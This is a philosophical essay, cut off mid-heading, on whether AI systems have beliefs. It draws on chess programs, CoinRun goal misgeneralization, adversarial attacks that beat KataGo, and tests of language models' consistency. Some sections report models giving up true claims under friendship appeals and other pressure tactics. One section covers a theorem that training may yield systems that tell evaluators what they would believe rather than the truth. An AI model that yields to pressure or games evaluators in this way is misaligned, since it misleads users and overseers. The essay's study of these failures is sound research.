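Nobody can list what a chimpanzee's brain represents, but a chess program's designer can inspect everything it stores and every rule it follows. Dennett gave an example in which this doesn't settle what the program thinks. In a review of Fodor's *The Language of Thought*, he reported that the designer of one chess program had said of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early."

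The remark was useful, because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The program had many explicit representations, but none of them meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". Dennett used the example against Fodor, for whom a belief that guides behavior is a sentence in the head. Fodor replied by distinguishing the data a program works on from the rules it works by. His theory requires the data to be explicit but allows some of the rules to be built in. This reply protects the theory but leaves open whether the designer's remark was true.

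### Information that a system has but does not represent

The philosopher Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, asks what the remark that a chess program thinks it should get its queen out early could be describing. A program with no rule about early queen moves might still contain the rule "in circumstances C, make it a goal to deploy the highest-rated piece". If C often arises early in the game, the program will set itself the goal of deploying the queen as it runs, and the remark will describe an explicit goal. Cummins finds this possibility uninteresting and assumes that it never happens. He is then left with what he calls inexplicit information, which is information that a system has although no symbol in the system has that content. He describes three ways in which a system can have it.

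Some information is implicit in the order in which a system does things. Suppose a program for finding faults in circuits checks the capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When it reaches the instruction to check the capacitors, it has the information that the power supply is all right, even if it has no record of this in memory. A chess program might consider its pieces in order, starting with the least valuable, and turn to the queen only if it finds no acceptable move for the others. If its designer wrote the scoring routine with the middle of the game in mind, the routine may favor aggressive moves. Few early moves are aggressive, so the program will reject its other pieces' moves and turn to its queen much too soon.

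Other information lies partly in the environment. Cummins imagines directions to his house that read "Two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon". They contain no address, and if he also gave you directions to Paul's house, you could find out whether he and Paul live in the same place only by following both sets in the street or on a map. Yet if you ended up at the bus depot, you could rightly complain that he had given you the wrong information. A chess program might likewise follow tactics for controlling the center of the board, none of which concerns the queen. If good opponents' replies leave only the queen to protect the program's knights, the queen will come out early. Cummins remarks that the goal of bringing the queen out early then really belongs to the opponent.

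Finally, a system can execute a rule without representing it. For example, a chess program might contain the instruction "If it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Cummins compares this to a rubber band, which stretches when pulled but does not represent any rule about stretching. The computer's disk may store a copy of the instruction, but that copy is read by the software that runs the chess program, not by the chess program itself.

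Cummins contrasts executing a rule with having it in memory, using the example of repairing appliances. A novice believes that an appliance won't start if it is unplugged, and infers that she should check the plug. An expert just checks the plug. If the expert has a rule in memory to check it, Cummins is willing to say that she knows what to do, though this does not mean she knows what the novice knows. If she only executes the rule, he denies that it is knowledge at all.

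### Whether the program believes it

Cummins allows that a chess program can have states much like beliefs. It represents where the pieces are and uses these representations as premises in choosing a move, and if it can learn, it can also test them against evidence. But it does neither with the rule that the queen should come out early. In the version where this rule is an explicit instruction, Cummins therefore says that the programmer believes it but the program doesn't.

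Dennett could answer that this is a dispute about a word, since by his 1971 definition an intentional system need not really have beliefs. His later view of beliefs as real patterns gives him a stronger answer, because he can accept everything Cummins says about the mechanism and treat it as an explanation of *why* the report is true. Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, agrees that we can't do without talk of beliefs in practice, but says that nobody has shown how to infer from this that there are inner states with definite contents. He compares Fodor's realism to early genetics, which made progress by treating genes as simple units even if nothing in the DNA exactly matches them.

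But Cummins's mechanisms do not all produce the same pattern. Against a weak opponent who never threatens its knights, a program that normally brings its queen out only to protect them will keep it at home, while a program with the explicit instruction will bring it out anyway. The designer's remark fits the program with the instruction much better, and Dennett could discover this by watching more games, without reading any code. He and Cummins could therefore agree that the remark is misleading when the queen comes out only because good opponents threaten the knights.

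They still seem to disagree about the program with the instruction. Suppose it loses a hundred games because it brings its queen out early. A person who thought she should do this would probably begin to have doubts, but the program will do the same in the next game. Cummins would say that the rule is not open to evidence. Schwitzgebel could reach much the same conclusion without asking what the program represents, because a readiness to change one's mind is part of the profile of a believer. So we can doubt that the program believes it should bring its queen out early without accepting that every belief must be an explicit representation.

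Another problem with the remark is that "It *likes* to get its queen out early" would have been just as useful to an opponent. The moves don't show whether we should explain the early queen by what the program thinks or by what it wants.

### Two doors

An agent has to choose between two doors, and there is food behind exactly one of them. If the food is on the left it is meat, and if it is on the right it is biscuits. Let p be the probability that the agent gives to the food being on the left. If it chooses by weighing values by probabilities, it picks the left door when

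p × (value of meat) > (1 − p) × (value of biscuits).

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, and the food is either meat behind the left door or biscuits behind the right. It picks the left. Perhaps it values meat and biscuits equally and is fairly sure that the food is on the left, with a probability of 0.9. The left door is then worth 0.9 and the right door 0.1. But perhaps it values meat twice as much as biscuits and thinks the food is probably on the right, giving the left a probability of only 0.4. The left door is then worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and the right door 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so it still picks the left. "It thinks the food is on the left" would be true in the first case and false in the second.

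Rearranging the condition shows how little the choice tells us. The agent picks the left door whenever

[p ÷ (1 − p)] × [value of meat ÷ value of biscuits] > 1.

We learn only that this product is greater than 1. For any p above zero, a high enough value for meat will explain the choice.

We can rule out some combinations of belief and preference by observing more choices. Suppose we keep adding biscuits, assume that twice as many are worth twice as much, and find that the agent switches to the right door when there are nine times as many as at the start. The original product must then have been 9. This rules out p = 0.4 with meat worth twice as much, because that agent would have switched once we had added a third more biscuits. It fits p = 0.9 with equal values, but it also fits p = 0.6 with meat worth six times as much, since 0.6 ÷ 0.4 is 1.5 and 1.5 × 6 is 9.

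If we know what an agent values, we can infer its beliefs from the point at which it switches from one choice to another. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that chooses between two treatments and is scored on curing the patient. Which treatment works depends on something the agent can't see. We can calculate how effective the agent thinks each treatment is from the point at which it switches between them. A theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt generalizes this method by showing how to recover a model of causes and effects from the behavior of agents that keep succeeding when someone changes the mechanisms around them.

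Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask how well beliefs inferred from an agent's behavior predict what it will do in unfamiliar environments. They derive bounds on its behavior there, which limit what anyone could predict from past behavior alone. However, they assume that a model of the world guides the agent, so their result can't show that a program has beliefs.

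We could also swap the food, so that the prize is biscuits on the left and meat on the right. If both agents know about the swap, the agent with p = 0.9 and equal values will still go left, while the agent with p = 0.6 that prefers meat will go right, since 0.4 × 6 is more than 0.6 × 1. But an agent that simply likes going left will go left whatever it thinks about the food. Researchers found very similar behavior in a video game.

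### The coin at the end of the level

Dennett relied on natural selection to justify his assumptions about what animals want, and training might seem to justify similar assumptions about a computer program. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, and training makes those that lead to reward more likely. If a program earned its reward by getting coins, it seems reasonable to assume that it wants coins.

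Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that this assumption can be wrong. They used CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and was the only source of reward. When the researchers moved the coin after training, the agent generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level, avoiding the obstacles as competently as before.

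We could say that the agent wants the coin and thinks the coin is at the end, or that it wants to get to the end and doesn't care about the coin. The researchers prefer the second description and call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. But they also suggest that such an agent "might not recognize the coin when it is positioned elsewhere", which sounds more like a failure of belief than a wrong goal.

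A further experiment helps to choose between these descriptions. The researchers changed the end wall so that the character could walk through it. An agent that wanted the coin and expected it next to the wall should have stopped there or come back to look. Instead, all 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. This also counts against the suggestion that it wanted to reach the wall. "It wants to move right" fits best, although *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the agent as having learned the goal "go to the end of the level". In an ordinary level, both goals lead to the same moves.

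But it isn't clear that the agent has a single set of beliefs and desires. It consists of an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates future reward and guides the actor's training. The critic's estimate was highest when the character was just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. If we treat this estimate as what the agent expects, then the agent expected reward at the wall and walked straight past it every time. A person might do this absent-mindedly, but absent-mindedness wouldn't explain such consistent behaviour.

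Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test of whether a program is pursuing a goal. They compare how probable its path would be if it came from an agent trying to reach some goal with how probable it would be if it came from a "device" that follows a fixed policy. In a simple grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that the path of a program that reliably went to the goal's old location came from an agent. For a program that had memorized one route and moved randomly when it started elsewhere, the probability was 0.07. The test makes Dennett's idea of a predictive gain more precise. However, the calculation includes the goals an agent might have but not what it might think about the layout, so it can't distinguish an agent that wants to reach the old square from one that thinks the goal is still there.

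Success rates are even less informative. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the standard way got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The trained agent could have got slightly more coins without looking for them, by avoiding monsters and lava, since a character that survives longer will run into more coins.

Langosco and colleagues found that the agent was much more likely to go for the coin if just 2 percent of its training levels had the coin in a random place. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the agent could then find them anywhere. So difficulty recognizing coins does not explain why the original agent ignored them. In its training levels, moving right always led to the coin, so nothing in training favored getting the coin over moving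 right.

Fido raised a similar problem, since his behavior might not settle whether he is looking for food or for something to chew. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89 percent of 102 cases, excluding those where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. Before this test, "it's looking for the yellow line" would have seemed an adequate report. Afterwards, "it's looking for something yellow" seems better, but another choice, say between a yellow gem and a yellow coin, might force us to revise that too.

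Later work has made these tests more careful. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses levels in which the intended goal and a substitute goal require different actions. When a program does badly there, the researchers also measure how well it achieves the substitute, which they never used in training. The results suggest that the programs could still pursue a goal but were pursuing the wrong one.

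We can sometimes read an agent's rules directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains agents whose policy is a decision tree, a branching series of simple tests that ends in an action. One agent was trained on levels where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The researchers could see from the tree that the agent had not learned the intended goal, and it got stuck when they moved the goal or the lava. Cummins would point out that the agent executes these rules without representing them. We can tell from the tree what the agent will do, but it doesn't follow that the agent believes the goal is in the corner.

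### "It thinks the group is safe"

In the game of Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) trained a program to exploit KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The new program led KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that the researchers judged much stronger than the best human players. Human amateurs could beat the new program, however. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from its games and used it to beat several Go programs without a computer's help.

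For most of a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent. Often it changed this estimate only one move before it lost the ring. Wang and colleagues write that it then "suddenly realizes it will lose". A spectator might say that until then, KataGo thought the ring was safe.

In this case we have evidence beyond the moves. It is implausible that KataGo saw the danger and was indifferent to it, since losing the group meant losing the game and it had been trained to win. It also gives its estimated chance of winning separately from its choice of move, as if the agent at the two doors had told us p. But this estimate is for the whole game, not the group, so we infer that KataGo took the group to be safe because it could hardly have been winning otherwise.

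KataGo has another output that seems closer to what the spectator said, an estimate of which player will own each point on the board. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses these ownership maps to measure the tension in a position, and the measure stays fairly stable across search depths. But Wang and colleagues explain that KataGo does not use this output to choose its moves. KataGo has it because learning to predict ownership speeds up training. So even if the map showed the ring as secure, that would not be why KataGo left the ring undefended. The map therefore does not meet Cummins's requirement that a belief be available as a premise in the system's own reasoning.

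A defender of explicit representation could look deeper in the network. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by one stone, which broke the ring in one of them. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer and then differed sharply in a few places in the 26th. Training KataGo against the attack changed its activity in the same places. These results suggest where the mistake arises, but they don't show that anything there means "this group is safe". Testing that would take other methods, such as probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a network's internal activity.

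Perhaps KataGo had no view about the group. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, say that such programs "fail to represent" ring shapes, which amateurs easily learn to recognize. Someone who fails to notice a threat need not think there is none. A walker who steps onto thin ice may never have considered whether it would hold. Still, we would normally say that she thought it was safe, because she would otherwise have stayed off it and was astonished when it broke. Similarly, KataGo defends threatened groups in ordinary games, and its estimate collapsed when the capture was imminent.

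KataGo is less like the walker in what it learned afterwards. From December 2022, its developer started a small share of its training games from positions with such rings, and KataGo became very good at beating the original attack. But Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers that beat later versions with rings of other shapes. They also put one version through nine rounds of attack and defense. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the defender, still won 81 percent of its games at a moderate level of search. Replacing KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer did not remove the weakness either. People see only slight differences between these rings, and someone who has learned to defend one can defend the others.

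If we say that KataGo thinks a group is safe, we should not suppose that its concept of safety is much like an amateur's. An amateur who thinks a group is safe can usually say what would make it unsafe, and can apply the concept to groups of any shape. KataGo's estimates usually track the danger to a group, but they fail for shapes that differ from ordinary ones in ways no amateur would think relevant. Stich raised the same difficulty about the dog Fido's beliefs about bones, but KataGo beats nearly everyone who has the ordinary concept of safety.

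Tseng and colleagues found another mistake that is hard to describe in terms of belief. One attacker got KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. KataGo needed to capture a stone in return, but a rule against repeating earlier positions did not allow it. KataGo had trained under this rule, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids. Saying that KataGo forgot the rule, or thought the rule didn't apply, would suggest that its reasoning went wrong at a particular step, and we have no evidence that it reasoned in that way. It is safer to say that KataGo had the information and did not use it properly.

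What KataGo thinks also seems to depend on how long it searches. It evaluates the decisive positions more accurately when it examines more continuations, although the original attacker still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Even if another minute's search would reveal the danger, we can say that KataGo now thinks the group is safe, just as we can say this of a player who would see the threat if she looked again.

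*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) examines Go programs that try to prove whether a group can survive, rather than estimate whether it is safe. A successful proof is a tree of moves that contains an answer to every relevant attack. When a solver finds such a proof, we can check each branch instead of inferring what the solver thinks from how it plays. KataGo produces no such tree for the ring. "It thinks the group is safe" is a claim about how KataGo evaluates and plays this position and others like it. We would have to withdraw that claim if KataGo began to defend the ring while its estimate of winning stayed the same.

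## What a language model's answers show about its beliefs

Unlike KataGo, which has no words for the positions it evaluates, large language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude produce little except words. Developers first train these neural networks to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous collection of text, and then usually train them further to give answers that people rate highly. If we tell one of these models Malcolm's story and ask where the cat is, it will probably answer "The cat is up the maple."

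A language model is the reverse of the dog, which has no sentence but runs to the oak, barks and waits, and would go elsewhere if it saw the cat move. The model produces a sentence but does not act in these ways. Malcolm died in 1990 and did not discuss language models, so this comparison is an inference from his contrast, not a view he held. He argued that someone can think that p without framing the sentence "p". It seems just as clear that someone can produce "p" without thinking that p. A tourist who reads "My brother is a dentist" aloud from a phrasebook may know that he has no brother.

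Hardly anything else the tourist says or does fits his sentence, but more of the language model's behavior fits its own. If we add that the only ladder is leaning against the oak, the model will probably suggest moving it to the maple. Some models also write programs, and one that has read that its user has a Linux computer will normally choose commands that work on Linux. So a model often shows some other behavior that fits its sentence, but not much, and nearly all of it is more text.

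Someone might deny that the model even says that the cat is up the maple. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues that words have meaning only if whoever produces them has the right kinds of intentions, and that language models cannot plausibly have such intentions. People can still learn truths from the outputs, according to the paper. But whether a model has intentions is about as controversial as whether it has beliefs, so this argument is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks that models have both.

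### Block's table of conversations

Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that always giving sensible answers would not be enough to show that a model thinks. He defended psychologism, the view that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. He therefore rejected the proposal that intelligence is the disposition to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says.

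Block's counterexample is a machine that stores a list, written by its programmers, of every possible hour-long conversation in which one party's replies are all sensible. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with that remark and types the next line. When the judge answers, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on. Its replies are as sensible as a person's, but all it does is look them up. Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence, and that the intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers.

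One objection to Block's machine, which looks up each reply in a stored list, is that nobody could build it. If the judge sends 30 messages and has only 1,000 to choose from each time, the list must cover 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, conversations. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's argument seems to need only the possibility of such a machine, because it attacks a claim about what intelligence is. But the size of the list matters if we treat sensible answers as evidence of intelligence. A real system that can answer a huge range of new questions sensibly cannot have stored all its replies, so it must work many of them out.

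It is less clear how much conversation we need before we can draw this conclusion. Block describes a program of about two hundred lines, written by Joseph Weizenbaum, that imitated a psychiatrist. It searched for key words, and if someone mentioned their father, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program privately.

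Psychologism does not require a thinker to work as we do. Block imagines Martians who trade with us and contribute to our journals, although their psychological mechanisms are very different from ours. He thinks it would be chauvinism to deny their intelligence. So a language model doesn't fail his test merely because it predicts tokens.

Block also argues that someone can pretend perfectly to be in pain without being in pain, but that anything that could pretend perfectly to be intelligent would, it seems, have to be intelligent. Belief resembles pain in this respect. A good spy can spend years saying and doing what a loyal citizen would, without believing in the cause. So even if a model's answers showed that it was intelligent, they might not show that it believes what it tells us.

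### Consistent answers and quasi-beliefs

We could avoid some of these difficulties by using a less demanding definition of belief. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) adopt Schwitzgebel's suggestion that, in terms of behavior, a language model believes that p if it consistently outputs p, or text that fits with p, when someone asks it directly. Schwitzgebel calls this "belief\*" because it leaves out the feelings, such as surprise, that are part of the full profile of a human believer.

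Ward and colleagues tested whether such beliefs are logically coherent. They asked models whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird and whether blackbirds have wings. A model that said yes to the first two questions counted as coherent if it also said yes to the third. The models were all from 2024 or earlier. Some were much more coherent than others, but the researchers found no clear trend across them. They acknowledged that questions with fixed answers give only a narrow view of what a model believes.

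Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, introduces the term "quasi-belief". A system has a quasi-belief that p if we can interpret its behavior as that of something that believes that p. Congdon's *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (2025) explains that some philosophers offer this definition as a theory of belief, but Chalmers only stipulates what his new word means. Very simple systems can have quasi-beliefs, and Chalmers's example is a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Congdon finds the term useful because it lets us say that Claude quasi-believes in the importance of animal welfare without settling whether it has beliefs like ours.

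Dennett similarly allowed in 1971 that an intentional system need not really have beliefs. The term "quasi-belief" leaves open whether "the model thinks that p" is literally true. It helps researchers ask whether a model's outputs are regular enough for anyone to interpret them this way, which is a question they can answer.

### Sixteen questions about one case

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) put this question to nine models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.6 Terra, using 500 cases in each of three areas. A model might read a patient's details and judge whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. It might read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players have hidden roles, and judge whether a certain player is the werewolf. Or it might predict which of two conditions in a social science experiment will produce the higher average result.

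For each case, they put 16 questions to the model in separate prompts. Three asked how likely something was and 13 asked for a decision. In some of the decisions the model could take a bet that won r points if the event occurred and lost one point if it didn't. If p is the probability of the event, the bet is worth taking when

p × r > (1 − p) × 1, that is, when p > 1 ÷ (r + 1).

With r = 2, a model should bet whenever it thinks the event is more than one-third likely. Other prompts stated this threshold directly, or stated that missing a real case was r times as bad as a false alarm. The best decision is the same in all three versions. In the example of the two doors, we could not tell what the agent believed without knowing what it valued. That problem is smaller here if the model follows the prompts, because they state the payoffs.

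Smolin and Wilder then asked whether a single number z, between 0 and 1, could account for a model's answers to all 16 questions about a case. For each yes-or-no decision j they assumed that

log-odds of "yes" = αⱼ + βⱼ × (log-odds of z), with βⱼ > 0,

where the log-odds of a probability q is the logarithm of q ÷ (1 − q). The values of αⱼ and βⱼ belong to the question and stay the same from case to case. A higher z can therefore only make "yes" more likely. This restriction is important because one number could in principle encode any pattern of answers, if the rule for decoding it were complicated enough.

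Smolin and Wilder inferred z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. They measured success with a concordance index, which measures how often the predictions rank two cases correctly. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the weaker ones scored much lower. For the best models, predictions stayed accurate even when Smolin and Wilder fitted their equations to two areas and two ways of posing the decision, then tested them on a third area and a third way of posing it. Using two numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. When they inferred z only from the probability the model stated, they kept over 90 percent of the predictive success.

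Weaker models were less consistent, often requiring a higher probability when the decision was a bet than when it came with an equivalent threshold. People are also sensitive to how a choice is framed, so this does not show that the weaker models have no beliefs. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even these models have degrees of belief but do not apply them as exact probabilities.

This is good evidence that the best models' answers about a case depend on something like a single estimate. It rules out the suggestion that they produce an unrelated string of plausible words for each question. But a simple risk calculator could do equally well. Suppose a programmer built one from a formula for the probability of kidney disease and 16 templates for turning the result into answers. One number would predict all the calculator's answers, but few people would say that the calculator believes the patient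 is ill. Smolin and Wilder accept that a skeptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

Unlike the calculator, the model can answer in much the same way about werewolves and many other things. Dennett would count this breadth strongly in favor of a belief report, since one short description predicts a great deal. Schwitzgebel could say that the models match only part of the profile. The "decisions" in these tests were also just answers, as no model tested a patient or lost any money. Smolin and Wilder leave to future work the question of whether belief reports predict as well outside such one-step problems.

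### Whether a model's answers survive pressure

A belief should also be fairly stable. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) ask whether language models have any beliefs that they protect because so much else depends on them. They chose five claims: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, that evolution is true and that 2 + 2 = 4. In each conversation they contradicted one of these claims, waited for the model to disagree, and then tried to change its answer without giving any specific evidence.

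They used four kinds of pressure: they appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model only repeats its training data and so has no real knowledge, used the model's earlier concessions against it, and criticized the way it was arguing. They counted a model as giving in if it endorsed the false claim or openly suspended judgment about the true one, but not if it admitted uncertainty while still affirming the true one.

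The researchers tested eight models in October 2025, and all of them gave in on every claim, usually within three to eight turns. The researchers report that appeals to friendship and trust were enough. In February 2026 they tested eight successors, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Some of these resisted the appeals to friendship and rejected premises that had led the older models to give in. But all eight eventually gave in too, typically after the researchers got the model to concede that its confidence was only a product of training and then pressed it to apply this to the claim in question.

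The study shows that such failures can happen but doesn't measure how often. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and counted a model as giving in if it did so in any of the five. They did not test people with the same conversations. They say in one place that a conversation continued for 20 turns whatever the model answered, and in another that it stopped when the model gave in. If it stopped, the study could not show whether the model went straight back to saying that the Earth is round, in which case it might only have been humoring the user.

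One of the prompts included the instruction to "genuinely adopt my position, not merely entertain it". Such instructions make it less likely that the model was openly supposing something for argument's sake, but they can't show that it had changed its mind. A student who has lost an argument about skepticism may say that she suspends judgment about whether she has hands, but when she then picks up her bag, we don't conclude that she has stopped believing she has them. We could test the model similarly by asking it, a few turns after it has written that the Earth is flat, for the shortest air route from Tokyo to San Francisco. If it calculated the route on a sphere, its statement that the Earth is flat would look more like a concession to the user than a belief.

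If everything else a model said also fitted a flat Earth, it would be harder to tell whether the model believed the Earth was flat. Sokol and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4o accepted the claim, then described ships fading into haze and a sun circling overhead like a lamp. They point out that people's beliefs also affect their other beliefs in this way, but that a model could produce the same description by reasoning from a supposition. The model could also be telling a story.

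### Playing a character

Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist at Imperial College London, argued in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that the better models become at mimicking human language, the more easily words such as "knows", "believes" and "thinks" mislead us into seeing them as more like people than they are. Ward and colleagues report that he and others later described language models as "role-playing" different characters. On this view, a model that says the Earth is round is playing a helpful assistant, and when it gives in to a determined user, it has switched to playing someone who agrees with him.

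The role-play view explains why the same model can argue for opposite conclusions in two conversations. It also fits Ward and colleagues' finding that in some settings a model's truthfulness matches that of its earlier answers in the conversation. Coherent answers do not refute the view, because an actor playing Galileo will say that the Earth moves, and reply sensibly if another actor improvises, whatever he himself thinks about astronomy.

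We can find out what an actor thinks by talking to him after the play. The equivalent is less clear for a language model, since any answer it gives may belong to another character. If the model never steps out of character, there may be no belief behind the performance, and it becomes harder to distinguish performing from believing as we do with an actor. A defender of the role-play view could still say that the belief belongs to the character and not to the model, just as Hamlet believes that his uncle is a murderer although the actor playing him need not believe this of anyone.

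Chalmers thinks that when we talk to a language model, we are talking to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, and that this entity, rather than the abstract model or the hardware, has the quasi-beliefs. When Smolin and Wilder let a model reason about the same case several times, its estimates differed systematically between runs, but answers from one run still helped to predict answers from another. So it makes sense to ascribe some beliefs to a single conversation and others, such as the belief that Madrid is the capital of Spain, to whatever the conversations have in common. It would be hard to dismiss an answer as part of a role if it stayed the same through many changes of character and affected the programs and plans the model wrote as well as its conversation.

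### Truth and approval

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever defend the opposite extreme, that systems such as ChatGPT literally have beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from ordinary descriptions of what these systems do, such as "it answers questions", and argue that answering a question implies knowing things and that knowing implies believing. Malcolm might have sympathized with starting from what people naturally say. But he also thought we must look at how a word is used in its surroundings, and the ordinary use of "answers" developed among people, who also do many other things that give us reason to say they know something.

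Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, consider a similar argument from knowledge to belief and find it too quick. We can learn facts from a dictionary, or which animals passed by from their tracks in the snow, but neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything. They think that a belief must also have truth as its standard of correctness. If a man isn't the head chef at a French restaurant, he makes a mistake by believing that he is, but not by imagining it.

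On their account, a model trained only to predict text may have no beliefs, even if it contains a detailed and accurate representation of the world. The representation's job is to help predict the next token, and a false one that predicted better would do that job better. If people then train the model further by rewarding it for being truthful, truth may become part of the standard of correctness for its internal states, which would make them beliefs.

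People can reward a model only for answers they *judge* to be truthful. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about whether training under this limit can make an AI system report its beliefs. They assume that the system has beliefs, which they represent as a causal model of its environment. An answer is truthful if it is true, and honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. For example, a football referee who wrongly thinks that his linesmen have taken bribes may honestly make a false call.

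They compare an honest system with an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer the evaluator would believe. Their main theorem has four conditions:

1. In training, an answer earns a reward exactly when it matches the evaluator's best guess.
2. The evaluator makes no mistakes in any of the training situations.
3. The evaluator does make mistakes in some situation outside training.
4. The training method is indifferent between all systems that perform optimally in the training situations.

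Under these conditions, training *may* produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. The theorem also assumes that questions ask only for a variable's value, that the developers and the system divide the world into the same variables, and that the system is not mistaken about what it observes.

The proof is that, as long as the evaluator is always right, answering truthfully and matching the evaluator earn the same rewards. A system that aims only to match the evaluator is therefore optimal in training, and an indifferent training method may produce it. Outside training, when the evaluator would be wrong, this system gives the wrong answer although it knows the right one. Suppose an engineer labels programs as correct or faulty and makes no mistakes in training. A system could learn either to say whether a program is correct or to say what the engineer would say, and the difference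 will appear only when a program has a fault too subtle for her to find. Similarly, training in CoinRun did not distinguish getting the coin from moving right.

The fourth condition already contains much of the conclusion, because Friedl and colleagues count a method as indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. They do not show that honest systems are impossible, or even unlikely. A training method might favor honest systems for reasons nobody has identified, or developers might examine a system's internal workings as well as its answers. Friedl and colleagues also prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes *during* training that the system can learn to predict, then in suitable environments every system that performs optimally will be dishonest.

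The theorem also limits what Smolin and Wilder's test can show. An evaluation simulator would answer the 16 questions about a patient as coherently as an honest system. The number z would then measure how strongly an evaluator would suspect kidney disease, and the model's own estimate, if it has one, might be different. This seems an unlikely explanation of those particular answers, but their coherence doesn't rule it out.

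Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, are more cautious than Cappelen and Dever. They argue that language models meet key conditions in several philosophical theories of representation. But a mind in the ordinary sense also needs stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence inconclusive on whether language models have them.

### Whether written reasoning is thought

Many language models now write a passage of reasoning before they answer. A model judging a game of Werewolf may write that a certain player's vote in the last round makes no sense if she is the werewolf, and then consider someone else. This looks like a record of entertaining a proposition without accepting it, a kind of record that no experiment on apes or jays could provide.

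Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases per area. After each passage, they asked the model several times, independently, for a probability. About half of the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which passage came before. Only the passage differed, so what the model had written must have influenced its answer.

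In Cummins's terms, the written sentence is plausibly an explicit representation. It is a symbol with a content, and the system seems to use it as a premise, much as someone doing long division uses the figures she has written down. KataGo's ownership map did not meet this condition. So if entertaining a proposition requires only producing a representation of it and working out what would follow, a model that reasons in writing probably entertains propositions.

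However, a passage can influence an answer by means other than its argument. If it ends by calling a player "very suspicious", the model might give a high probability because of those two words, regardless of the reasons before them. Researchers could check this by changing one premise, keeping the tone the same, and seeing whether the answer changes as the argument implies it should. Smolin and Wilder did not do this because they wanted to know how much separate runs agree.

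If entertaining a proposition means having it consciously in mind, the passage is weak evidence that the model did so. A model learns from human writing, which is full of phrases such as "it occurs to me that", and it would write such phrases whether or not anything occurred to it. Malcolm connected having unspoken thoughts with being able to report them later. A model can say afterwards which players it considered, but it can do so by reading the passage, which is still part of its input, and any other reader of the passage could give the same report.

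A model may also have considered something that it doesn't mention. The man who felt for his keys said nothing to himself about them, and a model may similarly use information about a player without writing it down. It could even choose which player to name as the werewolf before it writes anything, and then write a passage that leads to that name.

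## What a model's internal states add to its answers

If a model decides who the werewolf is before it writes any reasoning, its internal activity may already differ from that of a model that is still undecided. Researchers can look for such differences because they can record and change any number a network computes, which they can't do with a dog's brain. Realists about content and Dennett disagree about how much such differences matter. Realists think "it thinks she is the werewolf" is true only if some state inside the model has that content, while Dennett thinks a pattern in the model's behavior is enough.

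### How a probe works

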